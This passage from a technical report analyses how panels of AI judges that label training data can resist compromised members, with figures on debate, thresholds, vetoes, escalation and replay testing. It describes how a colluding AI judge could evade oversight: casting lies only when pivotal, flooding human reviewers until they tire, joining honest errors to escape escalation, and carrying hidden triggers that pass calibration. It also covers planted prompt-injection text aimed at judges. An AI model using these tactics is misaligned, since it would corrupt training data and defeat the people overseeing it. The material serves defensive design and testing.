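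*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the more useful comparison, between seven copies of one model voting once and seven copies debating for up to ten rounds. Debate was more accurate than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six and equal in one. Accuracy rose most for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 77.75% to 81.83% on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, and fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 81.80% to 74.00% on a set of reasoning questions. Most of the differences were smaller than their standard errors.

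Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats voting if, among other assumptions, at least one judge starts from the correct interpretation of the task and the judges' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. The independence assumption may not hold if judges copy each other, and the proof doesn't cover compromised judges.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach a less favorable result with a different model. Each judge keeps a weight for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives it. Take a judge with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which is a 60% belief in the right answer. Six peers with the same belief add 3.6 to the right answer on average and 2.4 to the wrong one, so the expected belief afterwards is

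$$\frac{3 + 3.6}{5 + 6} = 60\%$$

Debate changes individual judges' beliefs but doesn't make them more accurate on average. If one of the six peers is compromised and always gives the wrong answer, the right answer gains only 3 votes on average, and a judge's expected belief in the right answer falls to 6/11, or 54.5%, after one round.

In experiments with five agents, voting averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks with one small model, while the best form of debate reached 73.8%. With another small model, voting averaged 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%. Debate did slightly better than voting at labeling human preferences, but every method scored close to 50% on that task, so the result is weak evidence for using debate to label training data.

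Differences between the judges may matter more than the discussion format. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave about half the judges on each panel a false background belief, which kept accuracy near 50% by design. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But diversity can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues got their gains with copies of one model.

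### Agreement without better labels

Even when discussion does no harm to accuracy, it can remove the disagreement that tells a developer which labels to doubt. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether programs were correct, then showed each judge the others' verdicts and reasons for three rounds. The results are for the 291 programs, out of 600, on which every judge gave a readable reply in every round:

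| | Before discussion | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Correct majority verdicts | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong verdicts that were unanimous | 8 | 22 |

The panel was already unanimous on 95.2% of the programs after one round. Two thirds of its errors came with a split vote before the discussion, and none did afterwards. These programs were easier than average, because unreadable replies were most common on the disputed ones.

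Little of this comes from the judges' arguments. In the first round, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved toward the majority the judge had seen. Showing the verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity, and asking each judge to reconsider without any information about its peers produced 79.6%. A developer therefore needs to save the first votes before any second look, even one without discussion.

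Sharing assessments sometimes reduces accuracy as well. *POIROT* (2026) tested agents that vote on which member of their group caused a failure. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they became more unanimous in all nine tests, and in one test their accuracy fell by 49 points.

### When one member misleads the others

The measured harm from misleading agents varies widely. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which one adversary in a three-agent debate cut accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 points. In *MADBench*'s own test, three of five agents colluded, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. If a single compromised judge persuaded that share of honest judges on the panel of seven, accuracy would fall only from 90.1% to 86.7%.

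The colluding agents still changed 28.3% of the correct final answers to wrong ones. A majority vote would have done worse, since three colluders out of five outvote the other two. In Liu and colleagues' system, a separate coordinating model read all five responses and wrote the final answer, which may be why most of the correct answers stayed correct.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three honest agents in which one or more had read a false passage. When one agent was misled, debate was never significantly better than a vote among three agents with one similarly misled, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or all three were misled, debate beat voting by up to 24 points. A panel with a minority of compromised judges is closer to the first case, where voting does at least as well as debate.

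### Sealed votes first, discussion afterwards

A developer can keep some of the benefit of discussion by collecting independent votes first and limiting what the discussion can change:

1. Give every judge the same item and rubric in a separate session, without verdicts, summaries or opinions from other judges.
2. Store each verdict with its reasons and compute a provisional label. Run any outside check, such as a program's tests, at this stage.
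3. Open a discussion only if compromised judges could have decided the vote. With seven judges and $f=2$, they can't have decided a vote of 6 to 1 or 7 to 0, so those labels stand.
4. Have a trusted program pass on the judges' reasons without vote counts, and send everyone the same text. Otherwise a compromised judge could tell different members different things, as a treacherous general would.
5. Take a second sealed vote. For each judge, record both verdicts, the messages it read and its reason for any change.
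6. Change the provisional label only if a check confirms the reason, for example by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. Otherwise, keep the label or send the item for review.

Seven honest judges that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would need no discussion on about 58% of items. Two compromised judges could force a discussion by turning a 7-to-0 vote into 5 to 2, but the last step would prevent them from changing the label by persuasion alone.

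The reason for a change matters because judges often switch their verdicts to match the majority. In one of Shu's examples, a judge that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." Under the procedure, that change would not count. A judge's stated reason may not be its real one, so the program has to check the claim itself.

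The record also shows which judges are easily swayed. After one round of discussion, the judges had changed between 0.7% (GLM-5-Turbo) and 26.1% (Doubao-Seed-1.6) of their verdicts. Their ranking was almost the same when the peers' verdicts were random, so a developer can use made-up verdicts to measure how easily each judge is swayed before using the panel.

*Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) describes a system with a similar order, in which agents make proposals independently, discuss them, and then vote. About 20% of proposals changed during discussion. But the final vote gives more weight to confident agents, so a compromised agent could gain influence by claiming to be certain.

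Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure. It loses any improvement that checks can't confirm, such as a better judgment of tone, so it suits code and factual claims better than matters of taste.

### No judge should report last

Sealing the votes fails if any judge can see the others' votes before answering. Even honest judges follow early votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when agents could see them. A compromised judge that has seen the other votes can lie only when its vote would decide the label, or choose the ranking that best exploits a Borda count.

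On a panel with one operator, the program can simply send all the requests before it releases any verdict, set a deadline and treat a late reply as missing. If it asks a judge again after an unreadable reply, it must use the original prompt and keep the other verdicts hidden. Judges that can use tools must not have access to the files where the program stores the verdicts.

When several organizations run the judges and don't trust a common program, they can use a commit-reveal scheme. In the version in *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI systems, each auditor combines its vote $v_i$ with a random number $r_i$ and publishes only

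$$c_i = \mathrm{Hash}(v_i \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

The hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the vote and the random number, but nobody can feasibly recover the vote from the code alone. Without the random number, an observer could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. After the deadline, the auditors reveal both values, and anyone can check them against the code. Auditors that don't reveal their votes lose a deposit. Without this penalty, an auditor could wait for the others to reveal their votes and withdraw its own whenever that helped the attacker.

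A judge can copy another judge's vote even when it is sealed. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) mentions an attack on the online voting system Helios in which a voter posts a copy of someone else's sealed ballot without knowing what it says. In a commit-reveal scheme, a judge could publish the same code as another judge, wait for that judge to reveal its two values, and repeat them. Including each judge's name in the hash prevents this, because the copied code would have been computed with the other judge's name.

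## Abstaining and escalating when judges disagree

A panel doesn't have to label every item. The developer can accept a verdict only if at least $q$ judges vote for it, and escalate every other item to a stronger check, such as a human reviewer or a source lookup. Escalation prevents many wrong labels when some judges are compromised, but those judges can waste reviewers' limited time by disagreeing. It also doesn't catch items on which the whole panel agrees on the wrong label.

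*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI-written code for engineering simulations, uses three judges to assess each case separately and sends any disagreement to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra. One of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as the fourth model. If the two shared a hidden flaw, the judge could create a disagreement and the fourth model could then settle it in the judge's favor. The stronger check used to resolve disagreements should therefore share as little as possible with the panel.

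### How many votes to require

The threshold has a lower and an upper limit. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives both for a group of servers that store copies of the same data, when up to $b$ of them may report false values. A reader can trust a value that at least $b+1$ servers report, because the faulty servers can't produce that many reports alone. There must also be a large enough group of servers with no faulty ones, or the faulty servers could stop the system by not responding.

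For a panel with $f$ compromised judges, the first limit means that $q$ must exceed $f$, so that the attackers can't get a false label accepted by themselves. The second means that $q$ can't exceed $n-f$, because a correct label may get no votes from the compromised judges. If up to $e$ honest judges may also be wrong about an item, a false label can collect $f+e$ votes, and the correct one may get only $n-f-e$. The threshold then has to satisfy

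$$f+e+1 \le q \le n-f-e$$

which is possible only if

$$n \ge 2f+2e+1$$

With seven judges and $f=2$, the panel can tolerate a mistake by one honest judge, but only with a threshold of four votes, an ordinary majority. If the threshold is raised to five, a false label is accepted only when three honest judges make a mistake, instead of two. But a mistake by one honest judge can then stop a correct label from being accepted automatically.

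### Five votes out of seven

Take the earlier panel again, with two compromised judges that always vote wrong and five honest ones that are 80% accurate. If the developer requires five votes, the correct label passes only when all five honest judges are right, which happens on 32.8% of items. The false label passes when at least three of them are wrong:

$$10 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 5.8\%$$

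The remaining 61.4% of items go to a reviewer. The table compares this with other thresholds, and with a panel of seven honest judges:

| Votes required | Right, under attack | Wrong, under attack | Escalated, under attack | Right, no attack | Wrong, no attack | Escalated, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 85.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
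| 6 | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 57.7% | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 21.0% | 0.001% | 79.0% |

If a label needs more than five votes to be accepted, the two attackers can block every correct label, as the upper limit predicts. Even with a threshold of five, 15% of the labels the panel accepts under attack are wrong (5.8 out of 38.6). After review, 94.2% of attacked items end up with the correct label if reviewers never err, but only 88.1% do if reviewers are right 90% of the time.

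Assuming perfect reviewers, a threshold of five requires about three reviews for each wrong label it prevents relative to a majority vote on attacked items, and five reviews when there is no attack. It is therefore worthwhile even without an attacker if preventing a wrong label is worth more than the effort of five reviews.

AI judges rarely report uncertainty, so the program has to count votes to decide what to escalate. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from wargame judging, gave its AI judges the option to abstain, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The spread between the most and least generous judge also failed to predict which of the panel's rulings would flip (correlation 0.02), so a developer should check that disagreement identifies the doubtful items before relying on it.

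### Flooding the reviewers

Attackers can exploit escalation by dissenting as often as possible. In the example, one compromised judge raises the number of escalated items per 10,000 from about 1,430 to about 3,280, and two raise it to about 6,140. If the reviewers get tired and start approving whatever they see, the attackers can get a false label accepted without enough votes for it.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves the actions of AI coding agents. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The attacker hides one harmful action behind a series of harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer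 than about 100.

By the same formula, if every judge on the panel of seven were honest, the reviewer would have reviewed only 14 items after 100 ordinary ones and would still be fully reliable. If two judges dissented on everything, the reviewer would have reviewed 61 and would be 28% reliable.

These figures depend on an assumed fatigue curve. Turan didn't measure real reviewers, and neither did *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which trains a system to account for fatigue when deciding what to hand over. Still, it seems right that past some level, more escalation makes the labels worse.

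An attacker may be able to force escalation without compromising a judge. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes altered images that make a small model less confident, so the system passes them to a larger, more expensive model. The answers remain as good as before.

Crude flooding is easy to trace if the developer records which judges dissented. In the example, reviewers would find the two compromised judges wrong on every escalated item, and each honest judge wrong on about 27% of them. The developer also needs a rule for when the review queue is full. Falling back on a majority vote would bring back the 26.3% error rate, so leaving the excess items unlabeled is safer.

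### Joining an honest mistake

The compromised judges can also prevent escalation by agreeing with honest judges who are wrong. When three of the five honest judges make the same mistake, two compromised votes bring the false label to five, and no reviewer sees the item. The compromised judges can vote correctly on everything else, which keeps their error rates low and the review queue short.

This works on 5.8% of items when errors are independent, and more often when honest judges share their errors. In the earlier block-voting model, where the honest judges vote as a block on 40% of items, the panel accepts a false label on 11.5% of attacked items. Raising the threshold from five votes to seven lowers that only to 8.0%, and sends all the other items to reviewers. No threshold can catch a mistake that every judge makes, and Kohli's nine judges were all wrong together on 5.1% of items.

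*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a single panel of three judges, with no attacker involved, picked a side even though the evidence conflicted. One judge dissented in 13 of these cases, so a developer who escalated every split vote would have caught those errors. The judges were unanimous in the other 14, so escalating split votes would have missed them.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes a risk score that can flag doubtful verdicts even when the judges agree, and that needs no correct labels. It combines how uncertain the judges are, how far each judge's confidence differs from what the others' verdicts would predict, and how much the verdicts change when the program swaps the order of the answers or rewrites the rubric. The developer then sends the riskiest items to people. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the panel was wrong on 23.0% of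 all items but 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 34.3% on all items and fell only to 19.5% in the lowest-risk half. The score is also unlikely to help when several compromised judges give matching verdicts that are confident and stable, because it would rate those items as low risk.

### Setting the threshold from human labels

With a few hundred human labels, a developer can choose a threshold that meets a stated accuracy target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for a single judge that compares two answers. They accept its preference only if its confidence $c$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if the strongest model isn't confident either, the pair gets no label. The method works as follows:

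1. Collect human preferences for a calibration set, usually 500 pairs.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that pass.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds the chosen maximum, $\alpha$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting threshold then satisfies

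$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

For a target of 90% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$, if 200 calibration pairs pass a threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 of them. The limit is 7% rather than 10% because the sample may, by chance, show less disagreement than the true rate.

A judge's stated confidence is usually too high, so Jung and colleagues estimate it differently. They ask the same model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the probabilities. They then tested the whole method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

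| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs labeled | Runs that met the target | Runs that met it when GPT-4's confidence was taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 42.0% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0.1% |

Meeting the guarantee leaves more than a third of the pairs unlabeled. These tended to be pairs that people also disagreed about.

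The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs the judge will label later. The method still met its targets when the later answers came from models absent from the calibration set, but Jung and colleagues don't consider an attacker. The guarantee covers only average agreement, so a rare trigger that is missing from the calibration set could cause the judge to mislabel every pair the attacker cares about while still meeting its target.

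The mathematics also works with other measures of confidence, so a developer could instead use the number of votes for the majority verdict. However, a panel of seven judges allows only four thresholds, from four votes to seven, and the calibration would still fail to account for triggers.

### When to give judges a veto

A veto lets a small minority of judges block an answer, which is useful when judges are too lenient. They were too lenient in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), where fourteen models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

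Under their rule, feedback counts as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. They compared rules by how well each estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid. People had labeled the feedback of six models, and the table gives the largest error among the six:

| Rule | Share of votes missing | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 9.7% | 14.8% |
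| Majority vote, after repair | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Veto by four judges, after repair | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The veto's advantage is smaller than the drop from 14.8% to 2.8% suggests, because repairing badly formatted replies had already brought the majority vote down to 4.8%. Under the majority rule, feedback needed eight votes to count as valid, so every missing vote counted against it. The veto counts only explicit objections, so a missing vote has the same effect as an approval. Repairing the replies therefore made little difference to the veto's result.

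Ignoring unreadable replies is convenient when replies go missing by accident, but an attacker could use it to remove honest judges' vetoes with text that makes their replies unreadable. A developer can guard against this by escalating any item on which the missing votes could change the result.

The error rate for individual labels is also higher than the 2.8%, at about 9%. The veto caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback (a majority vote caught 19.2%) and passed 95.5% of valid feedback. Since about 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, the rule wrongly passed about 5.2% of items and wrongly blocked about 4.2%, errors that nearly cancel in an average. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find the best threshold, which was four. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no veto could have stopped it.

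The strictest version requires every judge to approve. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tried this with panels of one to six models that checked 492 database queries. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, since "every extra judge is another chance to veto." They argue that this trade-off is worthwhile when a wrong query can silently corrupt later work and a rejected one goes to a person.

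A veto makes sense if one kind of error is much worse than the other and a reviewer looks at what the panel blocks. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore group's own summary, describes flagged outputs as suspect, which fits this use. If the developer discards blocked answers instead, most good answers are lost, since the panel of seven honest judges would approve only 21% of them.

On a panel where any judge can veto, one compromised judge can block everything. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a similar attack on safety filters, in which the attacker makes a filter refuse legitimate requests, for instance by poisoning its fine-tuning data. To prevent compromised judges from blocking things on their own, the number of votes needed for a veto must exceed $f$, the number of compromised judges. If a panel of 14 requires four votes for a veto, it can withstand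 three compromised judges, but four could block anything they chose.

### Checking what the panel agrees on

Judges can all agree even on the worst errors, so some agreed items need checking too. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes a test for when to check them. Three small judges, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, decided whether short factual claims were true without looking anything up. The researchers used 300 true claims and 300 false ones for each of two kinds of error: altered numbers and altered names.

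The test measures how often judges accept the same false claims, using half of the data. If they do so much more often than independent judges would, the program stops trusting the panel's approval. The same judges then recheck every claim that the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. The policies compare as follows on the other half of the data, with results for altered numbers first and altered names second:

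| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 42.7% / 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Recheck only disagreements | 20.1% / 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% | 420 / 306 |
| JuryProbe: recheck accepted claims | 0% / 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 454 / 341 |
| Check every claim with references | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 900 / 900 |

Rechecking only the claims on which the judges disagreed left 20.1% of the claims with altered numbers wrongly accepted, because all three judges had approved them. JuryProbe removed these errors for about half the cost of checking everything. But it can't overturn the panel's rejections of true claims, so it still accepts only about 60% of true claims.

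JuryProbe's results depend heavily on the references. When a simple search program supplied references for scientific claims, JuryProbe reduced false acceptances from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. References didn't help with claims that contradicted themselves, and checking every such claim against a reference made the judges accept more of the false ones.

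Zhou and Lin offer no formal guarantee, and the test can go out of date. When they replaced the false claims with a kind not included in the test, a panel that had passed accepted up to 42.9% of them. Compromised judges would also pass if they behaved normally during the test. They would take part in the recheck too, so a developer who fears an attack should use something outside the panel to do it.

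A simpler safeguard is to check a random sample of agreed items. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) did this for four models that searched 15,600 company reports for numerical limits in loan agreements. Separate models read a sample of the reports in full. They confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four models had found one. They also found a limit in 16 of the 220 reports where all four had found none, or about 5% of such reports after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. Reviewing only disagreements would not have caught any of these 16 errors, which all came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received.

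If 1% of the agreed labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If errors are rarer, the sample must be proportionally larger to give the same chance. The developer should reserve reviewer time for these checks so that they still get done when there are many disagreements to review.

### If nobody reviews the escalated items

A developer without enough reviewers may drop the disputed items from the training data, which can work well. In *Judging the Judges*, dropping the most disputed 5% of responses improved a medical model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people agreed with 86% of the preference pairs its filter kept because two reward models agreed on them.

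The items dropped because judges disagree aren't a random sample. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), people often disagree about refusals, length, format and taste, so a filter that tracks such disagreement removes many examples of these choices. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) dropped the 1,161 of 8,800 questions on which two experts disagreed, which changed how common each label was. *PACT* (2026) removed 957 medical records with a similar filter and warns that the remaining cases may be too easy. Accuracy measured on the remaining items can also look too good, according to earlier work cited in *When LLMs Disagree* (2025). Higher average accuracy can hide a wider gap between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed for classifiers that abstain when unsure.

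It isn't clear how much the hard items help in training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), models trained with ordinary DPO did better on pairs with a large difference in quality than on close ones. The paper argues that close pairs are still informative if the training method handles them properly, and cites evidence that removing them can hurt truthfulness.

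If the panel drops disputed items, compromised judges can keep much of a topic out of the training data by voting wrong on it. Suppose a topic makes up 1% of 10,000 items and the two compromised judges always vote wrong on it. If the panel keeps only items with five matching votes, it keeps about 39 of the topic's 100 items, compared with 86 without an attack. About 15% of the labels on those 39 are wrong, compared with 0.5% normally. The topic's share of the training data falls from 1% to 0.45%.

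The developer can detect this by comparing the share of items the panel drops on each topic. Where that share is unusually high, the limited reviewer time is best spent labeling a random sample of the dropped items and putting them back. *RLTHF* (2025) takes a related approach, in which an AI model labels most of the data and people label only the examples it probably got wrong.

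## Testing a panel before and during use

A developer can test how well a panel withstands an attack before one happens. Given the judges' verdicts on a few hundred labeled items, a program can work out what would have happened if an attacker had controlled any of the judges. Repeating the test takes little compute because the program changes the stored verdicts instead of calling the judges again.

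### Replaying stored verdicts

The developer first sets a target, such as "with any two of seven judges compromised, the panel labels at least 70% of attacked items correctly". The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect each judge's separate verdict on about 500 items that people have carefully labeled.
2. Apply the aggregation rule and record the panel's ordinary accuracy.
3. Replace one judge with a simulated attacker that knows the rule and the other judges' reports.
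4. Count the pivotal items, and count the wrong labels when the attacker does as much damage as it can.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other judge, then for every set of $f$ judges. A panel of seven has 21 pairs and 35 sets of three. Include any larger group that shares a base model or software.
6. Compare the result for the worst set with the target.

If the worst pair leaves 369 of 500 items correct (73.8%), the lower 95% confidence limit is just above 70%, and the panel passes. The developer doesn't need to correct for having tested 21 pairs, because every pair has to pass.

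The simulated attacker can be simple. For yes-or-no votes, the program tries all the compromised votes on one side, then all on the other. For single scores combined by the mean, trimmed mean or median, it only needs to try the lowest and highest allowed values. Under Borda, it has to try every ranking. If the rule estimates weights from the verdicts, as Dawid-Skene does, a false verdict on one item can affect the results for other items, so the program has to rerun the rule on the whole archive.

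The developer should run three versions of the attack:

- **Every item:** this gives the overall share of pivotal items.
- **One slice only:** the compromised judges lie on a single topic and report normally elsewhere, which protects their records. The developer measures the error on that topic separately. A random odd word could occur in any item, so a random slice can stand in for that kind of trigger.
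- **In-range scores only:** the attacker must stay between the lowest and highest honest score for each item. Under a median with a minority of compromised judges, this does as much damage as unlimited scores. Under the mean, it does less, and the difference is the most that a filter for scores outside the honest range could prevent.

### A worked example with five judges

Suppose judges A to E label ten items. A is right on nine and each of the others on seven, so the weighted vote gives A three votes and the others one each. Under the four-of-five threshold, the panel escalates an item unless at least four judges agree. The last three columns list every judge that could change the outcome by changing only its own vote.

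| Item | Judges that are right | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Four of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | none | none | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | none | none | none |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | none | A | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | A, B, C, E | none | A | A, B, C, E |
| 5 | A, B, D, E | none | A | A, B, D, E |
| 6 | A, C, D, E | none | A | A, C, D, E |
| 7 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A | D, E |
| 8 | A, D, E | A, D, E | A | B, C |
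| 9 | A, E | B, C, D | A, E | A, E |
| 10 | B, C, D | B, C, D | A, E | A, E |

With no attacker, the majority vote and the weighted vote each get nine items right. The threshold gets six right and escalates the other four. The number of pivotal items depends on which judge the attacker controls:

| Compromised judge | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 6 |
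| B, C or D | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average over the five judges | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The weighted vote has the fewest pivotal items on average but by far the most in the worst case, so the average is a poor basis for choosing a rule. If A lies on every item, the weighted vote gets eight items wrong and the majority vote gets three wrong.

The threshold's high counts are less alarming because a single judge can usually change only whether the panel escalates an item. The exception is item 9, where A or E could join the three mistaken judges and get the wrong label accepted. The developer should therefore count wrong labels and extra escalations separately. If A lies on every item, the threshold gives two right labels and one wrong one, and escalates seven items.

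If two judges are compromised, the majority vote has five to seven pivotal items, depending on which two. Under the weighted vote, A and any other judge together hold four of the seven votes, so they decide all ten items.

### A public archive for comparing rules

A developer without stored verdicts can start with the collection that Acharya and colleagues released with RoPoLL. It has about 28,000 cells, each with one judge's scores for one item, along with reference scores. The 13 judges that scored both HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback can form 1,716 panels of seven, and the developer can test every rule on the same panels, items and simulated attackers. Keeping the same judges compromised throughout would be a new test.

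The archive records unreadable replies as zeros, which are also valid scores on HelpSteer 2. The UltraFeedback reference scores come from GPT-4, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a label is right.

A replay cannot show how one judge's message would influence another. The developer should also put a scripted judge into the real system and have it send extreme scores, late replies and unreadable text, to check that the program handles them as intended.

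### Testing the effect on training

The replay counts wrong labels but doesn't show whether they would change a trained model. To find out, the developer can train a small reward model on the panel's normal labels and another on the attacked labels, keeping everything else the same. The attacked items should make up the same share of the data as they would in real use, since 1% can be enough to change the model in some settings and far too little in others.

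Suppose the attacker wants answers to mention a certain product. The developer prepares 400 new pairs of equally good answers, with the product mentioned in only one answer of each pair, and counts how often each reward model prefers that answer. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a rise from 50% without the attack to 65% with it would be clear evidence that the model had learned the attacker's preference. Several training runs with each set of labels would show how much the result varies by chance.

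*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a quick test for a suspected trigger. A program scores the same two answers with and without the trigger in the prompt and checks whether the preference reverses. Repeating the test with a harmless word in place of the trigger helps, because any change to the prompt might reverse a close preference.

A reward model can learn a preference that hardly affects what a trained model writes. In the preference-training experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the preference the models learned carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts, possibly because DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between two responses and doesn't directly make the preferred one more likely. The developer should therefore also train a small language model on the labels and examine its answers.

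Training a model on a judge's labels can also reveal damage that label accuracy doesn't show. Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics preserved the judge's accuracy on the benchmark, but models trained on the resulting labels for benchmark data won only 43.1% of comparisons on helpfulness and 33.7% on harmlessness against models trained with the original rubrics.

### What existing test frameworks cover

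Two public frameworks automate parts of this work, but both mainly test single judges, and neither simulates a compromised panel member.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, which tests how well AI judges resist misleading text that people plant in the answers they submit. It covers 15 attacks, eight defenses and 13 models. The strongest attack, which combines several kinds of planted instruction, succeeded on translation tasks 94.55% of the time when judges scored one answer and 51.06% when they compared two.

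These percentages count a scoring attack as successful if it raises the score at all, after adjusting for any change in the answer's quality. In the comparisons, a judge that guessed at random would fail 50% of the time. No defense was best on every measure. Splitting the text into different tokens cut the success rate to 16.8%, but preserved only 29.7% of the judges' normal performance on harmless inputs.

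A developer can extend RobustJudge to a panel by running each attack text on all the judges and counting how many it fools on each item. The attack's success rate on each judge isn't enough, because a text that fools each of seven judges 30% of the time could fool them all on the same items or on different ones.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organization RAND for testing AI judges. The tool rewrites some test answers so that the correct verdict reverses. It changes others in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing, adding length or altering the spacing. It also repeats identical inputs and edits records of AI agents at work. In tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four.

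Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt judges more than changes in wording. The student essays support this only weakly, because judges gave the expected score 35% to 52.5% of the time after formatting changes and 37.5% of the time when the text was repeated. Most tests also used ten items per benchmark, so one item changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

The only panel result in the paper is for the best trio of judges on the agent records. The trio was 90.6% accurate, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

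### Monitoring a running panel

Once the panel is in use, the developer can regularly recompute the labels leaving out one judge at a time, and record how many labels change on each topic. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) does a similar analysis for a panel of three, counting how often two judges disagree and the third decides. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements it checked and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21.8%, and GPT-5.4 decided all of those.

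That much influence isn't suspicious in itself, because GPT-5.4's pass rate lay between those of the other two judges. A sudden rise in a judge's influence on one topic, compared with its own past, is a more useful warning sign. If the items have trusted labels, leaving out one judge at a time also shows which judges help. When Kohli did this with the panel of nine, accuracy rose in six of the nine cases, including by 1.3 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was left out.

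A judge can also change without notice when its supplier updates the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this by having the current judge repeatedly rescore anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled items. If the judge's scores on the anchors change, the judge must have changed, because the items and human labels haven't. In a test that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

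A common method tests the latest scores for a significant difference every time a new one arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test was another chance to be wrong. Li's alternative tracks the total of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on each new score that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it.

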